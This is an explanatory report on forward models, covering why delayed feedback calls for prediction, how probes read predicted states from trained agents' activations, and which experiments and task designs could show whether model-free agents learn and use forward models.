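# Finding forward models in learned agents by probing for predicted states

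## Forward models, learned agents and probes

A forward model maps the current state of a body and a motor command to the state that follows. Engineers build forward models into robots, and neuroscientists have argued for decades that the brain contains some. An artificial neural network trained only to act, such as by steering a robot, playing a game or moving a simulated limb, may also form one. One way to find out is to train a probe, a much smaller second model, to read predicted states out of the network's internal numbers.

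### Why late feedback calls for a prediction

The usual argument for forward models starts with the delay in sensing a reaching arm. Signals from the eyes, skin and muscles take time to travel and to process, so the brain's information about the arm is always slightly out of date. *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model*, a review, gives about 30 milliseconds for a visual signal to reach the first visual area of the cortex and about 80 to reach the parietal cortex. Correcting a movement by sight takes longer. Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007), in *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*, cite estimates of 100 to 300 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 5 to 15 centimetres. The body's own position sense is quicker, though not instant. When Abdulrabba, Facchini and Manson (2025), in *Investigating the Speed and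 Accuracy of Human Movement Corrections*, shifted a target by 3 cm during a reach, people corrected sooner if the target was a finger of their other hand than if it was a light.

A controller that steers the hand by delayed signals alone overshoots the target, according to *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* (Cabaraux, Gandini and colleagues, 2020). When the hand reaches the target, the latest signal still shows it short, so the controller keeps pushing. The correction back overshoots for the same reason.

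A made-up example shows how bad this can get. A hand starts at 0 cm, its target is at 10 cm, and at each time step the controller commands a move of half the remaining distance. With instant feedback, the hand moves to 5 cm, then 7.5, then 8.75, and settles. If the feedback is delayed by two steps, the controller receives a position of 0 for the first three steps and commands another 5 cm each time. The hand overshoots to 17.5 cm, swings back to about 4.4 cm, and turns round again.

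The remedy is to use the commands as well as the feedback. An efference copy is a copy of the motor command that goes to the forward model while the command itself goes to the body. In the toy example, the forward model just takes the last position seen and adds every move commanded since. At the third step, the last position seen is 0 and the controller has since sent commands of 5 and 2.5, so the forward model correctly predicts a present position of 7.5. When the controller steers by this prediction, the hand settles just as it did with instant feedback.

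A real arm has mass and momentum, so adding up commands is not enough. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, in *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, wrote down a simple version that allows for this. Their state x is the hand's position and velocity, u is the force on it, and y is what the senses report:

new estimate = Ax + Bu + K(y − Cx)

The first two terms are the forward model. The matrix A projects the hand's motion forward in time, and B adds the effect of the force. The last term corrects the estimate using the difference between the actual sensory signal and Cx, the signal expected from the current estimate. K sets how much this difference shifts the estimate.

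Wolpert and colleagues tested this on eight people, who slid a thumb along a line in the dark, stopped at a tone, and then moved a cursor to where they judged the thumb to be. People overestimated how far they had moved. The overestimate grew to 0.9 cm over the first second and then slowly shrank. The equation reproduces this pattern because errors in the prediction accumulate until sensory correction offsets them. Simple models that relied only on the senses or only on the commands did not reproduce it. To get an overestimate at all, Wolpert and colleagues had to set the effect of force in the model higher than its true value. People's tendency to under-reach when they point gives this assumption some independent support.

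This kind of evidence is indirect. Wolpert, Miall and Kawato wrote in *Internal models in the cerebellum* (1998) that there was still no direct evidence of a forward model in the cerebellum, the part of the brain where they expected one. Miall and colleagues later tried disrupting the cerebellum. Their 32 participants moved one hand slowly to the right without seeing it, then heard a cue to reach quickly for a target. On half the trials, magnetic pulses over the cerebellum followed the cue. The reaches on those trials started about 5 degrees off course, as if the hand were still where it had been 138 milliseconds earlier. When the hand had been moving left, the error was in the opposite direction, and when it had been still, the error was no larger than in the control conditions. Pulses elsewhere and startling clicks also made reaches less accurate, but to a smaller degree.

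A single patient shows more plainly what the efference copy contributes. *Accurate Reaching after Active But Not Passive Movements of the Hand* (Coslett, Buxbaum and Schwoebel, 2008) describes a woman who had lost much of her sense of limb position. Without looking, she could reach a target accurately after moving her hand to a landmark herself, but she reached very badly after her hand was moved there passively, when she had no command of her own to copy.

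### Forward models, inverse models and policies

In symbols, a forward model is a function

s' = f(s, a)

where s is the current state, a is the motor command (or action) and s' is the next state. Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, who uses "emulator" as another word for forward model, explains that "forward" refers to the direction of cause and effect. The body itself turns states and commands into next states, and a forward model imitates the body.

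An inverse model takes the current state and a desired state, and gives a command that would lead from the first to the second. There may be several such commands, so a body can have more than one inverse model.

A policy maps what the agent observes and remembers to an action. Unlike an inverse model, it does not need a desired next state as input. The goal is either fixed inside the policy or part of what the agent observes.

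The toy hand, with its target at 10 cm, has simple versions of all three. Suppose the hand is at 4 cm:

| Mapping | Input | Output | Toy hand at 4 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward model | current state, command | next state | a command of 3 leads to 7 |
| Inverse model | current state, desired state | command | getting to 7 takes a command of 3 |
| Policy | current state | command | half the remaining distance is 3 |

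The three agree here, which is partly why they are easy to confuse. But the policy gets the hand to the target without computing the number 7, and it has no input for a command other than its own. A forward model has such an input. Given a command of −2, which this policy would never send from 4 cm, it returns a next position of 2. This difference causes much of the difficulty in finding a forward model inside a trained network, because when a network reliably does the same thing in the same state, an observer has few chances to tell a prediction from a habit.

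### What training asks of an agent

A learned agent is a neural network that acquires its policy through training, by reward or imitation. Before training, its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its calculations) are more or less random.

In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the agent acts and the environment returns a score at each step. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is the expected value of

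r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Training by imitation starts from recordings of an expert, which pair each observation with the action the expert took. A common version adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of −log π(a | o), where π(a | o) is the probability the network gives to the expert's action a after observation o. This average falls as the network copies the expert more closely.

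Neither formula contains a term that compares a predicted next state with the actual one, so an agent could score perfectly on either without predicting the next state. Value functions, which many reward-trained agents also learn, are a partial exception because they estimate the total reward still to come. But that estimate is a single number, and very different next states can share the same value.

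The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the model-free approach as learning a controller without learning a model. In this report, a model-free agent is one trained without any component or training objective for predicting its environment. Model-based agents, such as Dreamer, do have such a component. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) explains that Dreamer learns a transition model, which predicts the next internal state from the previous internal state and action, and then trains its policy on trajectories that this model generates. The transition model is Dreamer's forward model, so researchers know which component to inspect.

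"Model-free" describes how people built and trained an agent. It leaves open what the network ends up computing, and there are reasons to think that some tasks would push it toward prediction. Delay is one of them, for a network as much as for an arm. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) gives the standard treatment. If an agent sees each state Δ steps late, its designers can give it the list

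(s_{t−Δ}, a_{t−Δ}, …, a_{t−1})

which holds the last state seen and every action since. This is the toy hand's recipe again, with the stored actions in the role of the efference copy. The list contains enough to infer the present state s_t (as a set of probabilities, if the environment is partly random), and ordinary reinforcement learning can find the best policy from it. But the policy may also go straight from the list to an action, without working out s_t on the way. So a delay makes a forward model useful to the agent, and stops short of making one necessary.

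In *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues (2026) gave networks a control problem close to that of moving a human arm. Their networks of 128 units send commands to six simulated muscles, and receive vision 70 milliseconds late and muscle signals 20 milliseconds late. Instead of using reward or imitation, a training algorithm adjusted the weights directly to reduce the distance between hand and target, with penalties for jerky movement, large muscle forces and large or unsteady activity in the network. The networks learned smooth, fairly straight reaches, although no term rewarded correct predictions. The reaches alone do not show whether the networks used a forward model or a well-tuned direct mapping, and Shahbazi and colleagues were studying a different question, how networks relearn a skill.

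### Activations and probes

Deciding between them requires looking inside the network. A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. A recurrent network also carries some activations over from one time step to the next. This memory matters for prediction under delay, because the network needs some record of its recent actions.

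*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, on an 8 by 8 grid. The agent has three recurrent layers, each of which keeps 32 unlabelled numbers in memory for every square, or 2,048 per layer.

A probe is a small model that an experimenter trains to predict a chosen quantity from the activations of an already trained agent. The agent's weights stay frozen while the probe learns. The experimenter runs the agent, records the activations h and the true value of the quantity at each step, fits the probe to some of these pairs, and tests it on others.

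A linear probe is a weighted sum,

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where ŷ is the probe's prediction and fitting consists of choosing the weights w and the constant b. If the quantity is a category instead of a number, the probe computes one such sum per category and picks the largest. The smallest probes in Bush and colleagues are of this kind. They read the 32 activations for one square and predict, for example, from which of four directions the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does. That makes five categories and 160 weights.

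A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with a layer or two, and it can pick up relations that a weighted sum misses. Suppose one activation holds the speed of a hand, and another holds +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward. The hand's velocity is the product of the two, which a nonlinear probe can learn but a weighted sum can't express. However, the probe then does the multiplication itself, so its success is weaker evidence about what the agent computes.

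For quantities such as positions and velocities, the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

In four made-up cases, the true next positions of a hand are 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm. Their mean is 5 cm, and their squared distances from it (9, 1, 1 and 9) add up to 20.

| Predictions (cm) | Sum of squared errors | R² |
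|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 (all correct) | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 5, 8 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 (always the mean) | 20 | 0 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 (in reverse order) | 80 | −3 |

R² can fall below zero, as in the last row, because a badly fitted probe sometimes does worse on new data than guessing the mean.

With Dreamer, an experimenter could skip most of this work and score the transition model directly. A model-free agent has no built-in forward model, so if training has produced one, the experimenter has to find it among thousands of unlabelled activations.

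## Saying what would count as a forward model

Researchers use the term "world model" for different findings. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) applies it to networks that represent the present state of their surroundings. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a useful world model to also predict how the environment changes when an agent intervenes. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained probes on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter network that controls robot arms. The probes could partly predict how the scene would change over the next steps, and the researchers concluded that OpenVLA has an internal world model.

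Anyone looking for a forward model has to say what kind of finding they have. The table lists six different claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A probe can read the current state from the activations | Accurate readings on new data |
| 2 | A probe can read the next state while the agent follows its own policy | Accurate readings of the state change, on new on-policy data |
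| 3 | A probe can read the next state for any candidate action | Correct readings for actions the agent would not have chosen, checked by executing them |
| 4 | The network makes the prediction, and the probe only reads it | Controls, such as the same probe doing worse on the agent's raw inputs |
| 5 | The agent's choices depend on the prediction | Changing the prediction inside the network changes the action as expected |
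| 6 | The network can run the prediction offline | Correct predictions for commands that the body does not carry out |

### Predicting the agent's own next step

An agent can represent the present without representing what comes next. For example, a network might control a paddle that has to catch a falling ball, seeing one frame at a time, with no memory, and moving the paddle toward the spot below the ball. A probe could read the ball's position from the network's activations. But a single frame doesn't show whether the ball is drifting left or right, so the probe could not predict the next change in position. It might still score well on the next position, which is always close to the present one. Molinari and colleagues avoid this problem by training their probes to predict the state change (the next state minus the current one).

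If the activations contain the full state, predicting the agent's next step can take almost no extra computation. The toy hand from the previous section halves its distance to the 10 cm mark at each step, so from position s its next position is 5 + s/2. A linear probe that reads s can learn this formula and be right every time. But the formula, like the hand's policy, has no input for a command. If an experimenter forces the hand from 4 cm back to 2 cm, the probe still predicts 7 cm.

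*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much larger a full model of an environment can be than a model of what one agent will encounter in it. In its example, the environment hides a single bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, the other holds it fixed, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. Suppose the reading is right 80% of the time. After a reset, one reading of 1 makes it 80% likely that the bit is 1. A second reading of 1 after a hold raises this to 94%, a third to 98%, and so on without end, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. Now suppose a simple controller chooses the actions and always resets after one or two holds. It gets at most three readings of the bit before resetting it, so a model with finitely many states can predict everything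 that will happen to the controller, but not what would follow ten holds in a row.

Real training data can leave the same gap. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) compares navigation models trained with and without action sequences other than the recorded one. One accuracy score was 31% without these sequences and about 80% with them.

Molinari and colleagues analyse the OpenVLA robot under a fixed policy, at horizons of 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. Their probes predicted the coming change better from the activations than from the embeddings, the network's initial encoding of the scene. This is evidence about what OpenVLA represents when it acts as usual, but it leaves open what the network would represent if the arm did something else.

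### Predicting the result of any action

Showing that a prediction depends on the action is only part of showing that a component is a forward model. *ForeTac* (2026) describes a robot with a component that predicts touch signals 16 steps ahead from the recent signals and a candidate action. When the researchers masked the action, the error in predicting markers on the touch sensor rose from 0.28 to 0.52 pixels, so the component does use the action. However, they scored its predictions against recordings of what the robot had done, which doesn't test predictions for actions the robot didn't take.

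A predictor can be wrong about what a different action would have done. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) took a recorded step of a simulated arm and found a different action that the predictor matched to the same outcome, with a lower prediction error than the real action. When the researchers executed both actions from the same starting point, the arm ended up in visibly different places.

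*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) gives a clear example of a model that represents the current state but mispredicts the effects of actions. Vakalis tested three versions of an engineered world model trained on video of a simulated running robot. Probes could read the robot's current speed from the model's activations fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6. Vakalis then applied the same motor commands in the simulator and in the model, and compared the effects on speed five steps later. The R² for the model's predicted effects was between −6.3 and −3.4, much worse than predicting no effect at all. The model's features as a whole moved in about the right direction, but the part of the change that mattered for speed did not, and it was about twice as large as it should have been.

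### Computing the prediction and depending on it

Even when a probe answers correctly for every action, it may be computing the answers itself. Suppose one of the toy hand's activations holds its position, 4, and another holds the command it has just received, −2. A linear probe can add the two and report 2, although the network has never added them, and the same probe works for any other values. Using a simple probe therefore offers limited protection against this error, so researchers also run control experiments.

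A network can also make predictions that don't affect its actions. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to choose actions and to predict future video. The part of the network that chose actions couldn't read the predicted frames, and the researchers turned off video prediction when the robot was running. The policy succeeded 91.8% of the time on a set of simulated two-armed tasks. Two variants that let the predicted video influence the actions scored 90.6% and 91.3%, while a version that never learned to predict video scored 83.8%. So learning to predict video helped the policy, probably by improving the features that both parts share, but using the predictions to choose actions added nothing on these tasks. The video part predicts from the first frame and the instruction, so it is closer to a forecast of the robot's usual behaviour than to a forward model.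 *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) describes a similar network with a prediction component that the researchers remove after training.

A prediction can influence actions without being turned into an image. In *iWAM* (2026), the policy reads the middle layers of a video model that has learned to predict the future, and the robot acts without generating any video. An experimenter who looked only for finished predictions would miss this influence.

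The opposite error is to find that an agent relies on a component and assume that the component predicts. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps by scoring candidate actions, partly with a component meant to predict the next screen. Removing the component lowered the agent's performance on unfamiliar tests by about 8 to 23 percentage points. Yet the component's predictions, measured in the network's own encoding, were further from the true next screen than a copy of the current screen was. The predicted change was in the right direction no more often than chance. The agent clearly needs the component for something other than predicting the next screen. Showing that damage to a component harms the agent is therefore not enough. A convincing intervention has to change the predicted state in a particular way and produce the action that suits the new prediction.

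A good probe score also shows little about how the agent uses the information. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares versions of a world model on a simulated block-pushing task. In four of them, the probe's R² for the state was 0.89 or 0.90, but task success ranged from 49% to 93%.

### Control and planning

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) distinguishes the use of forward models in motor control from their use in planning. In motor control, the agent uses the model to track a moving limb and correct the movement as it goes, as with the reaching arm in the previous section. In planning, the agent uses the model to compare the consequences of possible actions before taking one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, planned this way by searching through possible continuations of the game.

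Butlin and colleagues treat having a body as one possible indicator of consciousness. Because a program can plan without a body, they count a model of how outputs affect inputs towards this indicator only if the system uses it for control or perception, for instance to tell changes it caused from other changes in the world.

Control and planning leave different traces in a network. Control needs predictions for the commands the agent actually sends, over a horizon about as long as the sensory delay. In the simulated arm of Shahbazi and colleagues, that would be 70 milliseconds for vision. Planning needs predictions for commands the agent may never send, often many steps ahead. An experimenter who tests only for long imagined sequences could therefore miss a forward model used only to keep an arm on course.

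An agent can use a forward model without being able to run it offline. Butlin and colleagues describe a system, built by Friedrich and colleagues in 2021, that combined a forward model with delayed sensory input to estimate its current state, then used that estimate to guide its actions. A forward model can do this even if its only input is copies of the commands being sent to the body. In that case, the agent can't use the model to predict what an imagined command would do.

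*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a model built to answer such questions. At each step of a game, it predicts what the agent would observe after every candidate action. A second component estimates the value of each predicted result, and the agent executes only the best action. The agent succeeded 66.4% of the time, 9.5 points more than with a majority vote. Trying every action for real and picking the best result would have raised the success rate only to 70.4%.

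### A definition for states, extended to actions

Li and colleagues offer a definition of a world model precise enough to test, and it builds on the idea of a probe. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the real living room, and a camera turns it into an input x. The first part of the network turns x into activations h, and the rest turns h into motor commands. A person could also describe the room directly, by marking the robot's place on a floor plan. Call this description φ(W). In slightly simplified notation, the network contains a world model if a readout g recovers the description from the activations:

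g(h) = φ(W)

In practice the two sides need only match approximately. Both g and φ have to be simple. For g this often means linear, and for φ it can mean that a person could understand the description. Without the limit on g, the readout could compute the prediction itself, and any network that preserved its input would count as having a forward model.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" if no equally simple readout of the raw input would give the same result. This condition is easy to fail. Suppose an agent's input contains a ball's last two positions, 4 cm and 5 cm. At steady speed the next position is 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 cm, a weighted sum of the inputs, so finding that number in the activations doesn't show that the agent learned to predict it. More generally, Floris Takens proved that under mild conditions, a long enough series of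 single measurements already contains a copy of the full state of the system that produced them.

To be "emergent", a world model must also not be a simple function of the network's output. An agent's output is an action, and actions often resemble their effects. The toy hand's state change equals its command. OpenVLA's outputs also concern the position of the end of the arm, so the coming change the probes detect may partly be the movement the network is about to command. Comparing activations with embeddings doesn't rule this out, because the embeddings come before the network has worked out its command.

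Finally, a world model is "causal" if the network's output depends on it. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to continue product reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the review was positive. Researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing that unit's value. The definition does not require a world model to be causal, so a network can have a world model in one part of its activations even if its later layers read only the rest.

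All this covers states, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. The following extension is this report's own. Let U(h, a) stand for the activations after the network has taken in an action a, and before any observation of the result has reached it. The network contains a forward model if

g(U(h, a)) = f(g(h), a)

for every candidate action a, where f gives the true effect of an action on the described state. On the left, the network updates its activations and the probe then reads them. On the right, the probe reads the state first and the real effect of the action is applied to that reading. With the toy hand at 4 cm and a command of −2, the right side is 2, so the probe should read 2 from the updated activations. The timing matters because once the result is visible, the network can copy the answer from its input.

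If the two sides match only for actions the agent would have chosen itself, the network has passed the weaker test of predicting its own next step. If the environment is partly random, f should give the average outcome, which Vakalis writes as E[q(s′) | s, do(a)]. Here q is the quantity of interest, and do(a) means that someone set the action instead of leaving it to the policy.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) sets similar conditions for engineered models, which have one component that encodes the state and another that moves it forward in time. The encoder should recover the state from observations, and the predicted sequence should follow the real dynamics. A model-free agent has no separately built U, so the experimenter has to find a point in the network's processing after it receives the action but before it receives the result.

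The extra conditions also apply here, and the toy hand fails one of them because its next position is just its current position plus the command, which a linear probe could compute from the inputs. So even a network that satisfied the equation perfectly would not have "learned" a forward model in Li and colleagues' sense.

### Whether the agent has to use it

An accurate predictor is arguably a forward model even if the agent ignores it. The definition by Li and colleagues allows this for states. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, similarly holds that a system understands a property of a target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, connects to the target in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. Memorised answers don't count, but the system need not act on its predictions. There is also a practical reason to count predictors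 that the agent ignores. Molinari and colleagues propose reading the expected change from a robot's activations so that a person can veto an action in advance, which requires the prediction to be accurate but doesn't require the robot to use it.

Butlin and colleagues, by contrast, require that the agent use the forward model, and Li and colleagues themselves give a good reason for this requirement. With enough activations to choose from, a linear probe is likely to find some simple feature of the world that the network never uses. This worry is stronger for a model-free agent, because training adjusts a computation only through its effects on the agent's actions or, in many agents, on its estimate of future reward. Training could not improve a forward model that affected neither. Such a model could be accurate as a by-product of something else, but it is more likely that the probe constructed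 it.

Strictly, a network can have a forward model without using it, because a forward model is just a mapping. To show that a network has one, we need at least correct predictions for any action and evidence that the network computes them. Correct probe readings aren't enough, because the probe can compute the predictions itself, as the toy example with 4 and −2 shows. The OpenVLA probes don't meet this minimum yet, because the experiments never varied the action. Before using a forward model to explain what an agent does, we also need to establish whether the agent's choices depend on the model's predictions.

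## Choosing an agent and a task that call for prediction

It makes sense to start with an agent that would do worse without prediction, because searching a network for a forward model takes a lot of work and the result is hard to interpret if the agent never needed one. The search may find nothing only because the task was too easy, or the probe may have learned to make the predictions it appears to find in the network.

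### Tasks that a simple reaction can solve

Many control tasks have solutions that react to the present state and never compute the next one. A standard example is cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart back and forth to balance a pole hinged on top of it. When the cart is heavy and the pole is nearly upright, the pole's motion is approximately

angular acceleration = kθ + u

where θ is the pole's tilt, k depends on gravity and the pole's length, and u is the agent's push, in suitable units. Suppose the agent sets its push to u = u₁θ + u₂ω, where ω is the speed at which the pole is tilting. The pole then settles upright whenever k + u₁ and u₂ are both negative. This policy consists of two fixed numbers, and no part of it predicts anything.

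Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, used this task to show how wrong a model can be and still be useful. They picked the coefficients of an imaginary pole at random, found values of u₁ and u₂ that would balance it, and applied those values to the real equation. The real pole also stayed up for a wide range of imaginary poles.

For example, suppose k is 10 for the real pole and 20 in the model, so a motionless tilted pole falls with twice its true acceleration in the model. An agent that relies on this model might choose u₁ = −30 and u₂ = −8. Then k + u₁ is −10 in the model and −20 in reality, and both poles settle. If the model instead puts k at 2, the agent might choose u₁ = −5, which balances the pole in the model but lets the real one fall, because 10 − 5 is positive. So a policy can work even if the model behind it has large errors, as long as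 they are of the right kind. Even when an agent's designers derived its policy from a model, success at the task is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts well.

### What makes a forward model useful

Missing feedback gives an agent a reason to predict, just as delayed feedback did for the reaching arm. If the agent sees nothing for several steps, it has to act on an estimate of what has happened in the meantime, and its own commands are often the best information it has.

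A body with complex dynamics makes that estimate harder to get by a shortcut. Adding up recent commands works for the toy hand but not for a real arm, where the same muscle force has different effects at different postures and speeds. But complex dynamics alone may not be enough, because an agent that always sees the full state can learn a complicated policy directly, without computing the next state.

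Outside disturbances give the agent a different use for prediction. Suppose the toy hand is at 4 cm, receives a command of 3 and ends up at 9 cm. A forward model would have predicted 7 cm, so the other 2 cm must have come from something else, such as a gust of wind. An agent with this information can correct for the wind in its next command. If the wind is steady, however, the agent can correct for it without a forward model, by keeping a running total of its past errors and pushing harder as the total grows. Engineers call this integral control. Gusts that change quickly and at random are a better choice for the experimenter, because a running total reacts to them too slowly.

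Missing observations can also lead an agent to learn something other than a forward model. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes blind agents that learned to find their way to a target in new environments by sensing only their own motion. They reached the target 95.1% of the time, while agents without memory almost never did. After experiments that included transplanting the memory of an agent that had finished its route into a second blind agent, the researchers concluded that the agents build and use map-like representations of their surroundings.

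A map records where things are, which is different from predicting what a command will do. Because these agents sense their own motion, they can track their position by adding up the movements they measure. Someone looking for a forward model would do better to delay the motion signal too, or withhold it on some steps.

### Hiding the environment from the agent

Freeman and colleagues tested whether hiding observations could make an agent learn a forward model. They reasoned that brains evolved under pressure to survive, without any separate pressure to predict accurately, so prediction might also appear as a side effect of training an agent for reward.

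In observational dropout, the agent sees the real environment at each time step only with probability p. The rest of the time it receives the output of a second small network, the model, which takes the previous observation and the agent's last action and produces a substitute for the next observation. The previous observation may itself be a substitute, so during a long gap between real observations the model runs on its own output. The next real observation corrects it. The policy receives no signal indicating which kind of observation it is getting.

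The researchers trained the policy and the model together to maximize reward in the real environment. The training never compared the model's output with the true next observation, so the model could improve only by helping the policy choose better actions.

The toy hand shows how this could work. As before, its target is at 10 cm and its policy halves the remaining distance. Suppose its model underestimates every movement by a fifth, and the agent sees the real position only at steps 1 and 4.

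| Step | Real position (cm) | Does the agent see it? | Position the policy receives | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | no | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | no | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 9.8 | yes | 9.8 | 0.1 |

The model is wrong at steps 2 and 3, but the hand still ends up close to the target. If the policy had kept receiving the last real position, it would have commanded 5 cm three times and the hand would have reached 15 cm. Training with a reward for being near the target would therefore favour this model over no model, but would do little to correct its remaining error.

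The main experiment used a harder version of cart-pole, in which the agent must first swing the pole up. A policy that is only a weighted sum can't do this, because the agent has to add energy to raise the pole and then remove energy to keep it upright. A score above about 500 means the agent swings the pole up and balances it most of the time. Agents could still solve the task when they saw the real cart and pole on one step in ten on average (p = 10%). At p = 5%, they solved it half the time.

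These scores don't show what the model had learned, since the policy might just have become good at coping with poor information. Freeman and colleagues therefore trained new policies entirely inside the learned models, then tested them on the real cart-pole. They did this ten times for each value of p. A mean score above about 300 means the new policy swings the pole up and balances it briefly. Below that, the pole usually keeps spinning or the cart runs off the screen. Policies trained in models learned at a p of about 3 to 5% could work on the real task, although they did not solve it completely. At high values of p, the agents did not need a model and never learned one.

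This comparison is useful for choosing a test case because it varied how often the agents could see. The cart and pole were the same at every value of p, so their dynamics alone can't have made the agents learn a model.

The transfer test also gives some evidence about how the model handles candidate actions. A policy that starts from scratch tries many actions that the original agent would not have chosen, and it could not learn to control the pole in a model whose predictions did not depend on its actions. But the test does not measure the model's accuracy. As the random poles showed, a badly wrong model can still produce a policy that works, although such luck is less likely in the swing-up task. In one learned model, the best policy balanced the pole at a slant, but on the real cart-pole it swung the pole up and kept it balanced for a while before the pole fell.

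Freeman and colleagues attribute these errors to what the agent needed. An occasional look at the real pole is enough to keep it balanced near the upright position, so the model mostly had to learn the swing-up. Even so, models of this kind gave better policies than a model of the same size trained directly to predict the next observation. That advantage disappeared when the researchers made the directly trained model ten times wider.

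In a second experiment, the agent moved around a grid, collecting apples and avoiding fires, and saw only the 5 by 5 squares around it. The researchers could compare the model's output with the true next view square by square. When the agent moves right, an ideal forward model would shift everything in view one square to the left and guess only the newly visible column. A typical model trained at p = 75% predicted the next view reliably after moves down or right, but not after the other moves. This was enough for the agent to do well. Averaging over all the moves would have hidden this difference and made the forward model look mediocre.

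The design of the model also mattered. One version applied the same small calculation at every square and had 1,201 parameters. A fully connected version had 10,650 and could have represented the ideal shift more closely, but agents using it did reliably worse. The gap was small, even though this version's outputs bore no recognisable relation to the next view. Freeman and colleagues compare it to the memory of a recurrent network, which can be useful without being easy to interpret. They compared its outputs directly with the true view, so they could have missed a prediction encoded in another form, which a trained probe might have found.

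The third experiment used a car-racing game with images as input. Agents could still drive around the track when they missed 70% of the frames. The model predicted small movements of the car relative to the road and some upcoming turns, but during one long gap it predicted a turn that wasn't there. Its predictions also tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view.

The researchers then froze the model and trained a new linear policy on its hidden activations alone. On average, these policies performed best with models trained at a p of around 40%. If p is too close to zero, the agent sees too little of the track and the model gets worse. Hiding more of the environment therefore helps only up to a point, which depends on the task.

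These agents only partly resemble the agents a probe is meant for. Freeman and colleagues gave them a separate network where a forward model would be useful, and its outputs have the same format as the observations. As with Dreamer, an experimenter can give that network an action and read its output without a probe.

### Judging an agent by its design

When the agent already exists, an experimenter can still ask whether its design and training favored learning to predict. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues examined the architecture, training and tasks of three systems to judge whether each was likely to have learned a model of how its outputs affect its inputs, and to use that model for perception or control.

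The first system, PaLM-E, is a language model that also takes in images. It plans a robot's actions in words, and a separate policy network turns the words and the camera's view into movements. The language model learned to predict human text, and the policy network learned to imitate people controlling a robot. Butlin and colleagues found it hard to see how the combined system could have learned a forward model, because it was never trained on the effects of its own outputs. Outside causes also changed little in the training environments, so the system had little need to learn to distinguish its own effects from other events.

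They saw a slightly better case for the policy network alone. Its input includes some past observations, so it could detect that a block it is supposed to push east is moving north, and correct its push. But this only requires comparing earlier and later observations given the task. The policy network had not learned how its commands affect its observations.

The second system is the virtual rodent from *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019). It is a more natural candidate because a single network learned from reward to control a complicated body. The body has 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on its head, touch sensors in its paws and proprioceptive input from its joints. The network learned four tasks: jumping over gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart. The network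 is recurrent, so it can use what it has recently sensed and done to interpret new inputs.

Butlin and colleagues thought this architecture could plausibly learn a forward model, but doubted that the tasks required one. Only the rodent's own actions changed the environment. The rodent also seemed able to succeed by combining a few standard movements, such as running, jumping and rearing, which may need little correction while under way. A fairly simple policy might therefore have been enough.

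The rodent's inputs give a further reason for doubt. According to Merel and colleagues, they include its joint speeds and the velocity, acceleration and rotation of its body, so it doesn't have to work these out from earlier observations and commands.

Merel and colleagues measured how closely patterns of activity inside the network matched patterns of behaviour. The policy layers, which produce the actions, mostly reflected fast movements. Activity in the core, another part of the network, changed more slowly and reflected the task and longer stretches of behaviour. Even the layers closest to the output did not strongly encode forces or the details of movement. These results don't show whether any layer predicted the next state.

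A forward model that helped with fast corrections would more likely form in the policy layers than in the core, because Merel and colleagues trained the core only to help estimate future reward. The policy layers read the core's activations, but errors in choosing actions did not change the core's weights. The policy layers also receive the body's sensory signals directly.

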